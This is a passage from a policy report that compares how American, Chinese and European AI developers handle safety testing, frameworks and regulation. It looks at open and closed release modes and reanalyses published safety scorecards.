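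California law covers the practice for which Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta in 2025. Meta's framework did not commit it to publishing its assessments, but a company of Meta's size that withheld them today for a model above the threshold would break the law. American developers of large models can therefore no longer legally withhold safety test results by publishing the weights instead.

SB 53 probably did not cause American developers to write their frameworks. Legislators recorded that such documents were already an industry practice among the major developers, though they found the reporting inconsistent. Any difference between American and Chinese companies that existed before the law must have had another cause. The law mainly makes the promises harder to abandon. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify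 the change.

The threshold could leave out some capable models, since it counts only the computing power the developer itself used. A company that trained its model on another company's outputs, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing, might reach similar abilities with less. A start-up below the revenue line would also not have to publish a framework. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are far above that line, so their coverage would depend on computing power.

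Other states are adding rules. New York's RAISE Act will apply to large frontier developers from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a measure, SB 315.

### A federal review for closed models

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. Developers that opt in give the government access 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware reported that the order rules out mandatory licensing and uses a classified benchmark to determine which models are covered, with the National Security Agency setting the threshold.

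On 4 August officials told American companies that the review would not apply to open-weight models. The exemption reportedly covers both Chinese models (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*) and American ones (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). It may be temporary. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now", and Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were already considering whether to extend the review to open models. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

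The US review is the clearest case of a government treating open and closed developers differently. It examines only closed models, although open developers have the stronger technical reason to test before release. The exemption is likely meant to help the US compete with China, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The exemption also covers models that many people use. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall (2026), *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

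The exemption is partly defensible because a government can download an open model and test it without asking anyone, as Webster mentions American and British evaluators have done with leading Chinese models. However, they can test it only after publication, too late to affect the decision to release. Alibaba also seems unlikely to give American security agencies early access to its closed Qwen4-Max, so a voluntary review would probably reach few Chinese models even without the exemption.

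The review complicates comparisons between developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic undergo more official testing than Meta does for its open models, part of the difference will come from Washington's decision to exempt open models and would not appear in a country that tested both kinds of model. Agreements with the federal testing centre already mostly involve companies with closed flagships. The Decoder lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as having agreed to submit models, and four of these five are the American companies with closed flagships in this report's table.

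Outsiders may learn little from the testing. The centre has no permanent leader, runs on an annual budget of $10 million and has published no new research in recent months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Companies that submit models may still fix the problems the centre finds, but outsiders cannot compare the results.

A second voluntary arrangement does not distinguish between open and closed release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. Of these, Meta and Nvidia develop open models. The signatories promised internal controls during training and use, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the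 year and to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All six signatories are American, so if they keep these promises, the accord could produce a difference in practice between American developers and others.

### Rules on services and content in China

China has binding rules on generative AI. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to open and closed models alike and mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. Özcan and colleagues found that they give less coverage to issues specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected abilities. Webster describes the rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on political censorship and monitoring.

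The duties apply to services offered to the public. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots must meet them in China, whether or not the companies publish their models' weights. Someone in Brazil who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it privately is not operating such a service. Chinese law still affects the safeguards in downloaded models, because developers build some political restrictions into the weights before release, as Webster notes. The safeguards it affects mostly concern politically sensitive answers, and a user abroad can train them away like any other refusal.

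China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised as Framework 2.0, imposes no duties linked to capability. Neither it nor the Interim Measures has an equivalent of the EU's 10^25 threshold, above which a developer must test for dangerous abilities. A Chinese company that publishes dangerous-capability evaluations therefore goes beyond these rules, as DeepSeek did when it released the summary of its risk policy in December 2026.

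Published rules may matter less in China than elsewhere, because officials can intervene without them. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Because it did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how closely anyone in government examined the models. Xi Jinping's speech on AI in July 2026 does not settle the question, since he both encouraged openness and called for stronger measures against loss of control. The draft export restrictions of October 2026 suggest that Beijing's tolerance has limits.

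### Headquarters or market

The binding rules in the EU, California and China mostly depend on where a company does business or how large a model it has trained. A company based outside the EU must follow the AI Act once it makes its model available there, and the Commission counts a download as making it available. SB 53 defines frontier developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of where they are headquartered. China's measures apply to services for the Chinese public. OpenAI therefore has the same duties in Europe as Mistral, and so does DeepSeek if its models qualify.

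Enforcement depends more on location. A fine is easier to collect from a company with European offices and customers than from a start-up in Hangzhou that has neither. A closed provider can avoid the AI Act by refusing European customers, and the Commission can pressure it by threatening its access to the market. Both options are less effective once the weights are public, because a developer cannot easily keep its files out of Europe and officials cannot remove copies that people already have. Market rules are therefore weakest against foreign developers with open models, which include most of the Chinese companies in this report. Nationality and release mode both contribute to that weakness, so anyone who compares American and Chinese developers without accounting for release mode would attribute all of it to nationality.

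### Mistral and Meta under the same law

Mistral's record suggests that strict law at home does not necessarily produce careful developers. The Paris company signed the whole Code of Practice, yet in July 2025 it had only its framework for moderating inputs. Meta refused to sign the Code but already had a full safety framework. In 2025, at least, a company's attitude to the Code was a poor guide to its safety practice.

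Timing may explain much of this. The basic duties took effect only in August 2025, and the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The safety duties also apply only if a Mistral model qualifies as a systemic risk. Mistral's thin framework in 2025 was therefore compatible with the law, but being European did not lead the company to act before the law required it.

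The better test began in August 2026, when the grace period ended. Mistral now has to evaluate any model it trains above the threshold for systemic risks and, as a signatory, write a framework for managing them, whether or not it publishes the weights. If Mistral does this only after August 2026, that would be good evidence that law can change an open developer's behaviour. It would be weaker evidence that nationality shapes safety practice, because the same duty applies to OpenAI, Meta and any Chinese company with an equally large model on the European market.

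## What expert scorecards show when developers are grouped both ways

Companies under the same laws have behaved quite differently, so it makes sense to compare them directly, and two published scorecards allow this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practice as a whole, while a team led from Stanford and other American universities measures what developers disclose. Both scorecards contain enough detail to regroup the companies by release mode and by nationality, though neither was designed to separate the two effects.

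### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, chosen mainly because their models ranked highly on a public leaderboard in April. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies.

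Seven experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

Three of the domains match the three safety practices in this report fairly well. "Risk assessment" covers evaluations, "safety frameworks" covers frameworks, and "current harms" covers safeguards, along with military work and harmful incidents. The other three are "existential safety" (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), "governance and accountability", and "information sharing". Half of each company's score therefore comes from domains outside those practices. Averaging only the three relevant domains still puts the companies in the same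 order, with Z.ai and Alibaba tied.

| Company | Score | Country | Flagship in June 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | US | Closed | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | US | Closed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | US | Closed | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | US | Closed | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | China | Open | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | China | Closed | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | US | Closed | No |
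| DeepSeek | 0.47 | China | Open | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | France | Open | No |

Even Anthropic earned only a C+. The average scores look quite regional, at 1.78 for the five American companies and 0.64 for the other four, even though the Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one" because the three failing companies came from the US, China and Europe.

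### How much each grouping accounts for

The calculations in this part are this report's own and use the institute's published scores. They measure how much of the variance, or spread, in the companies' scores each grouping accounts for. The squared distances of the nine companies' scores from their overall average (1.27) add up to 5.72. When each distance is instead measured from the average of the company's own group, with American companies in one group and the rest in the other, the sum falls to 2.80. Nationality therefore accounts for about 51% of the variance.

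Grouping developers by release mode requires deciding whether to count Meta and Alibaba as open or closed. Meta had only recently moved to a closed flagship, Muse Spark, and Alibaba had a closed flagship alongside many smaller open models. The table gives the results for each classification.

| Grouping | Average of first group | Average of second group | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American / other | 1.78 | 0.64 | 51% |
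| Closed / open, with Meta and Alibaba closed | 1.63 | 0.56 | 40% |
| Closed / open, with Meta closed and Alibaba open | 1.78 | 0.64 | 51% |
| Closed / open, with Meta and Alibaba open | 1.90 | 0.77 | 49% |
| Closed / open, with Meta open and Alibaba closed | 1.69 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Top three / other six | 2.32 | 0.75 | 85% |

If Meta counts as closed and Alibaba as open, the two explanations cannot be separated, because the closed companies are exactly the American ones. If both count as open, release mode accounts for 49%, nearly the same as nationality's 51%. If both count as closed, which is the most accurate classification for June 2026, release mode accounts for 40%, somewhat less than nationality.

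Nationality also seems to explain more than release mode when the two are combined. With both companies classified as closed, the two factors together account for 52%, about one percentage point more than nationality alone and about 12 more than release mode alone. However, this result depends entirely on Alibaba, the only company that is both closed and not American. It scored about as low as Z.ai, which publishes its weights, and if it had scored 2.0 the comparison would be very different.

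The split between the top three and the rest explains far more of the variation in scores than release type or nationality does, and more than any other division of the nine into two groups would. But this division was chosen after seeing the scores, so it was bound to fit them well. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may share something that Meta and xAI lack, such as older safety teams or more years of testing frontier models. Capability alone is a doubtful explanation, since xAI has also built models near the frontier but scored below two Chinese companies.

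### Why nine companies prove little

Sorting nine companies into two groups at random would account for one eighth of the variance on average, or about 12%. The figures for nationality and release mode are well above that. Only three of the 126 possible groups of five companies have a total as high as the American companies', so a group picked at random would match them about 2.4% of the time. The equivalent chance for release mode is three in 84, or about 3.6%, if Meta and Alibaba count as closed.

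Both figures are below the conventional 5%, though both calculations again assume that the companies are independent. The scores probably differ by group, but the two ways of grouping put mostly the same companies together, so the figures cannot show which factor causes the difference.

A single company can also change the result a lot. Without xAI, nationality would account for 77% of the variance among the other eight companies, and release mode for 57%. Nationality would then look like a strong explanation instead of a moderate one. The index covers only three of the six Chinese developers in this report's table, and adding Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance could change the figures at least as much as removing xAI.

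### Comparing companies that share a country or release mode

Comparisons between similar companies are more informative than the averages. Meta and xAI are both American, and both had closed flagship models when the institute collected its evidence, but Meta scored twice as high as xAI. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. xAI's nationality and release mode stayed the same between editions, so neither explains its fall.

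The experts found what one called "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which contained no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They saw no sign of a serious safety team. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot on a large scale to make sexual images of children and other people. The experts credited Meta with a more detailed framework, more internal and external evaluations, and rewards for outsiders who find safety flaws.

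Meta's rise came as it was moving its flagship from open to closed, but it had also changed its leadership, and the experts thought its attitude to AI risks had shifted afterwards. Its case alone therefore doesn't establish which change mattered. Closing the model could have helped by keeping safeguards in place. According to the institute's evidence, Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Publishing the weights would have removed any of those safeguards that ran on Meta's own servers. However, Meta could have tested an open model just as thoroughly.

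The American companies' scores also vary a good deal. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, while the American average is only 1.15 points above the others' average. Someone who knew only that a developer was American and closed could not predict whether it ranked first or seventh.

Mistral can be compared with DeepSeek and Z.ai because all three had open flagships. If stricter law at home made developers more careful, one would expect Mistral to score highest of the three. It scored lowest, with 0.33 against 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Z.ai, and less than half the 0.74 average of the three Chinese companies. These scores count against the view that nationality matters because of the laws it brings, but less than they seem to, because the European Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

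The grouping "American and other" also puts a French company with three Chinese ones, although their governments have little in common. The four are alike mainly in not being American, so a gap between the groups could reflect something about the American industry, such as its money or some founders' long-standing interest in AI risk, more than anything about the Chinese government or the EU.

The most useful comparison would be between a Chinese developer with closed models and Chinese developers with open ones. Alibaba is the only Chinese developer in the index with a closed flagship, and its score of 0.87 is almost the same as Z.ai's and well above DeepSeek's. On this evidence, closing a flagship did little for a Chinese company's score. But Alibaba is a poor test case because it publishes the weights of many other models and opened its next flagship two months later. ByteDance would be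 a better one, but the institute did not grade it. The 2026 index also has no American developer with an open flagship, now that Meta has moved to a closed one, so we cannot use it to measure the effect of release mode within the US.

### Results by domain

An overall score can hide differences between kinds of safety practice. The next table gives each group's average in each domain, with Meta and Alibaba counted as closed. These averages are again this report's own calculations, and they are rougher than the overall scores because they are based on the published letter grades.

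| Domain | American (5) | Other (4) | Closed (6) | Open (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Grades for risk assessment split most clearly by country. Every American company passed, though xAI only with a D-, and every other company failed. Release mode does not explain Alibaba's failing grade, because its flagship is closed and a company can test a closed model before release at least as easily as an open one. The institute's staff found no mention of tests for biological, cyber or other dangerous capabilities in the documents for the Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral models they examined. Z.ai reported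 its GLM-5 model's result on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but only to advertise the model's abilities.

The safety frameworks domain has a similar pattern, since only the five American companies had published a framework by June. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. Nationality predicts which developers had a framework slightly better than release mode does, because Alibaba had a closed flagship but no framework. Even xAI, which the experts considered far from careful, had published one.

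The countries differ least on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F. Grades in this domain rest partly on benchmarks. These measure how models respond to dangerous requests, so they mostly capture model-level safeguards. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max preview scored highest, with 0.98 out of 1, against 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Mistral's Large 3. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 came first with 0.94. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.86 on AIR-Bench, slightly above the 0.83 average for the four American companies with results.

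Chinese models do worse on other benchmarks in the index. One measures how well AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, resist attacks, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored 41.5 and 44.5, while GLM 5.1 scored 75.8 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 90.9. But xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 90.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.0. The gap between the best two developers and everyone else is again larger than the gap between countries.

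Harmful incidents also lowered some American companies' grades. The experts pointed to lawsuits that blame OpenAI's and Google's products for self-harm and deaths, and to a $375 million jury finding against Meta over child safety. Because American courts and journalists bring such cases into the open, this part of the domain may make companies with many American users look worse relative to companies whose users live elsewhere. The grades don't show how large this effect is.

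The domain averages suggest that evaluations and frameworks follow nationality more closely than release mode, while current harms follows release mode more closely. In current harms, the gap between closed and open companies is 0.72, against 0.46 between American companies and the others. This fits the mechanism described earlier in this report, since publishing weights affects safeguards most directly. However, the whole difference between the two gaps comes from moving Alibaba's C- from one group to another.

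### Where the index may be biased

The experts mostly graded what companies had published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it. The problem is worse for Chinese companies, because at least some of them have tested models without announcing it, as the South China Morning Post reported of DeepSeek in 2025. A failing grade for risk assessment may therefore mean that a company published no tests, even if it ran some.

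The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation in every domain and explaining that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because their regulators expect other things of them. This could have made the companies' grades higher as well as fairer. The institute wrote in its recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", so they seem to have received some credit for rules they had to follow anyway. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain and one works in Beijing. This may also have affected the grades, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

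The survey is a more serious problem, because the five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the five with the highest scores. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Whether a company responded accounts for 61% of the variance in scores, more than nationality or release mode under any of the classifications above. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the experts information they would otherwise have lacked, such as how long outside testers had access to a model.

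The survey probably did not cause most of the difference, though. A company that takes safety seriously is more likely both to fill in a long questionnaire and to have safety work to report. Responding also did not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release, and it failed risk assessment along with the Chinese companies that had said nothing. For outside testing, at least, the experts did not have to infer from silence that Z.ai had commissioned none.

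One indicator, whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, counts directly against open weights. According to the evidence, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published their flagship weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. It is fair to include this in a safety grade, since anyone can undo the refusals of a published model. But it makes the score a partly circular test of release mode, because publishing weights lowers the grade by definition.

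The effect on the results is small. If the experts gave the nine indicators for current harms equal weight, going from an A to an F on this one would lower a company's grade for the domain by 0.44 and its overall score by 0.07, compared with a gap of 1.07 between closed and open companies. Another indicator, on privacy, slightly favours open developers because it includes whether users can run the company's best model on their own computers.

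For those two indicators, the experts also received conflicting evidence about release mode. The fine-tuning evidence lists the weights of Meta's flagship as protected, while the privacy evidence lists them as available for private hosting. The privacy entry is probably left over from the time of Llama 4.

Several indicators under information sharing depend on where a company does business, such as whether it signed the EU's Code of Practice or took part in a G7 reporting scheme. China is not in the G7, and a Chinese company with no European customers has less reason to do either. Such indicators build some of the effect of nationality into the score, much as the fine-tuning indicator does for release mode.

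Finally, the evidence is six months old, which matters most for DeepSeek. Its failing grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks were fair in June, but they are now outdated because they predate the outside evaluation of V4 Pro in November and the policy summary in December.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gives a different result on release mode. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then challenge their scores. The scores depend less on expert judgment than those in the AI Safety Index, but they measure how much a company discloses about its work, which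 is only loosely related to the quality of that work.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that companies with open flagship models tended to score higher than those with closed ones, and that American companies scored slightly higher than others.

The companies can be regrouped as before using each one's average over 15 areas that the team charted, such as training data, risks and usage policies. The first row of the table covers all 13 companies. The other rows cover only the eight that the AI Safety Index also includes, which leaves out IBM, Midjourney, Amazon, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs and the business software company Writer. All figures are percentages of the points available and were calculated for this report.

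| Companies and areas | Open | Closed | American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13, average of all areas | 51 | 37 | 45 | 37 |
| Shared eight, average of all areas | 33 | 33 | 37 | 27 |
| Shared eight, risks only | 13 | 28 | 32 | 7 |
| Shared eight, safeguards added in later training only | 7 | 44 | 40 | 13 |

Neither release mode nor nationality accounts for much of the variance in scores across the 13 companies. Release mode accounts for 11% and nationality for 3%, while a random grouping would account for about 8% on average. The open developers lead only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues make the same point, noting that these two average 81, while the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average only 30.

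Open developers earn some of their points by publishing the model itself. One of the 100 indicators is whether the weights are public, and anyone can read a published model's size and structure from its files. On basic information about the model, open companies averaged 80% and closed ones 13%. Publishing this information helps researchers, but it does not mean that a developer has tested for dangerous capabilities.

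In the areas closest to safety practice, however, American developers among the eight shared companies disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than the others did, and so did closed developers. The gap between countries was larger for risks, and the gap between release modes was larger for safeguards, roughly as in the AI Safety Index. The comparison includes only three open companies, so this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

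Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Two had open flagship models and two had closed ones, and three were American. Developers can therefore release models openly and still publish risk tests. However, IBM and AI21 Labs, the two with open flagships, were not competing to build the most capable models. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and developers of small models can publish risk results with less fear of what they will reveal.

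The two scorecards classify three of their eight shared companies differently. Wan and colleagues counted Meta and Alibaba as open and Mistral as closed, based on each company's flagship model as of May 2025. A year later, the three companies' flagships in the AI Safety Index had the opposite release modes. Alibaba's difference reflects the choice of model more than a change in the company, since its Max line was already closed in early 2025.

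Their rankings barely changed, however. By total score among the eight, Meta rose from fifth to fourth and Alibaba from sixth to fifth after their classification went from open to closed, while Mistral, which went from closed to open, fell from seventh to eighth. These changes are in the direction one would expect if release mode mattered, but if it strongly affected how much a company does or discloses about safety, one would expect larger changes. The companies' nationality stayed the same, and perhaps their commitment did too. The scorecards measure different things, so this is suggestive at best, but it counts against release mode as the main explanation for a company's general standing.

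As with the AI Safety Index, companies that cooperated with the graders scored higher. The seven that wrote their own reports for the Stanford-led team averaged 55% over the 15 areas, while the six whose reports the team compiled from public sources averaged 28%. This difference accounts for 39% of the variance. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, did not reply to the team's invitation, but it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey the following spring.

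The kind of customer a company serves accounts for even more of the variance, at 59%. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 67%, against 31% for the rest. Business customers often ask suppliers for documentation, which is bound to affect the scores. None of the twelve developers in this report's main table belongs to this group, so the finding does not help explain the differences among them. But customer type can outweigh both release mode and nationality when a scorecard includes companies with different kinds of customers.

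## Which developers publish safety tests and safety frameworks

The scorecards combine many kinds of evidence into one grade, and they mostly reward companies for what they publish. The publications that bear most directly on safety practice are safety frameworks and the results of safety tests on particular models. Anyone can check whether these exist without judging their quality, so they offer a simpler way to test whether country or release mode matters more.

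### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

The largest count of published safety tests covers only Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that researches the AI industry, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun), according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in October. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information that didn't meet the firm's definition of a published safety result.

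To count, a disclosure had to give a specific result for a named model on a subject such as harmful answers, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). A general statement that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe did not count. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

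That last rule lowers the percentage a good deal. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. The 857 releases also include 116 research models, and the count starts before ChatGPT's release. So 3.6% is a poor estimate of the share of Chinese flagships with published tests. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name versions and sizes differently.

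The figure for results at launch is most worrying for open models, because developers cannot recall them. But SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the count alone can't show that Chinese developers publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release smaller ones that might do badly under the same rules. An American rate could be many times higher than 3.6% and still be low.

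Comparing open and closed Chinese models would be more useful. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis recorded each release's licence and whether its weights were available, so the firm has the data, but neither news account separates the results for open and closed models. Grouping the releases by company would not help, because The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* lists all nine companies among the publishers of strong open models.

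Even comparing open models with closed ones could mislead. Alibaba has published many small Qwen models while keeping most of its Max line closed, so the open group would include many minor variants that nobody tests separately, and that alone would make it look worse. A fair comparison would use only flagships, such as ByteDance's Doubao among closed models and DeepSeek's among open ones.

SemiAnalysis said that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control (a system escaping human direction). The nine companies include Alibaba and ByteDance, whose flagship models are closed, so the closed developers had done no better on this measure than the open ones. The measure is coarse, because a model with published tests in two of the three areas would fail it, as would a model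 with none.

### Who has published a safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. The deadline was February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Seven of the twelve developers compared here were among the original 16: the five American companies, Mistral, and Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu. A few more companies joined later.

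The next table shows what each developer had published. The first nine rows are based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute did not cover the last three companies, so their rows use METR's 2025 list of published policies.

| Developer | Flagship | Original Seoul signatory | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework |
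| OpenAI | Closed | Yes | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Open until 2025, then closed | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| xAI | Closed | Yes | Risk Management Framework |
| Mistral | Open | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Open | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Open | No | None by June 2026; policy summary in December |
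| Alibaba | Closed | No | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Open | No | Not on METR's list |
| Tencent | Open | No | Not on METR's list |
| ByteDance | Closed | No | Not on METR's list |

All five American signatories had a safety framework, while Mistral and Z.ai had none 16 months after the deadline. Those two companies publish their flagships' weights, and the American flagships were all closed by June 2026, so release policy and nationality explain the difference among these seven companies equally well.

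Meta and Mistral changed their release mode in opposite directions, and neither change affected whether they had a safety framework. Meta had one in July 2025, when its best model was the open-weight Llama 4, and issued its current one in April 2026, around the time it moved to a closed flagship. The Stanford-led team counted Mistral's flagship as closed in May 2025, and the institute counted it as open a year later. Mistral had no safety framework at either time. These are only two cases, but they separate release mode from nationality better than a comparison of averages does, because this approach compares each company with itself.

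Nationality does not explain everything either, since companies outside the United States also publish frameworks. METR's list includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, all of which signed in Seoul. Signing did not guarantee a framework, but of the twelve developers in the table, only signatories had published one by June 2026. The companies that signed may already have intended to write one, or the promise may have put pressure on them. If it did, Chinese companies published less partly because most of them never signed.

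DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a Chinese document last updated in July 2025. Among other things, it asks companies to define realistic baselines for risk and to test their systems regularly by simulating attacks. A company can do both without telling the public anything. In December 2025 Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that none of the three had a public framework, although Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. The institute still found no framework from any of them six months later.

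DeepSeek's December 2026 policy summary is the only known later publication by a company in the bottom half of the table. It's just a summary, but neither explanation would have predicted it, because DeepSeek is both Chinese and open.

The frameworks also vary in quality. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's has a far lower threshold for catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but analyses how an attack might unfold only for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind gives no figures for the harms it wants to prevent. Meta uses benchmark scores to sort models by cyber risk but discloses no such thresholds for biology and chemistry.

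The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The existence of a framework is therefore limited evidence of a company's safety practice. Meta does at least state what it would test for, unlike Mistral, but a framework that a company can rewrite itself is a weak constraint in any country.

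### Dangerous-capability tests of flagship models

Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, and test reports show whether it did. The institute's staff reviewed the documents for nine flagship models and recorded which dangerous capabilities each company reported testing for. A dash means they found no mention of such testing.

| Developer | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Deception | Manipulation |
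|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | – | Benchmark score only | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – |
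| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – |

The pattern for tests is the same as for frameworks. All five American developers reported tests in at least four of the five areas, and the other four companies reported none that the institute accepted as a risk assessment.

The American reports differ a lot in depth. Anthropic had nine biology specialists and two chemistry specialists probe Claude Opus 4.7. It was not confident that the model wouldn't help people make known weapons, so it applied its stronger set of protections. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD scientists and used several outside evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the American and British governments' testing bodies. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with other models on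 a few tests and did not place it in any risk tier.

Four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) also tested versions of their models with refusals removed or reduced. Developers that publish weights need this test most, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral described none in the documents for their flagship models.

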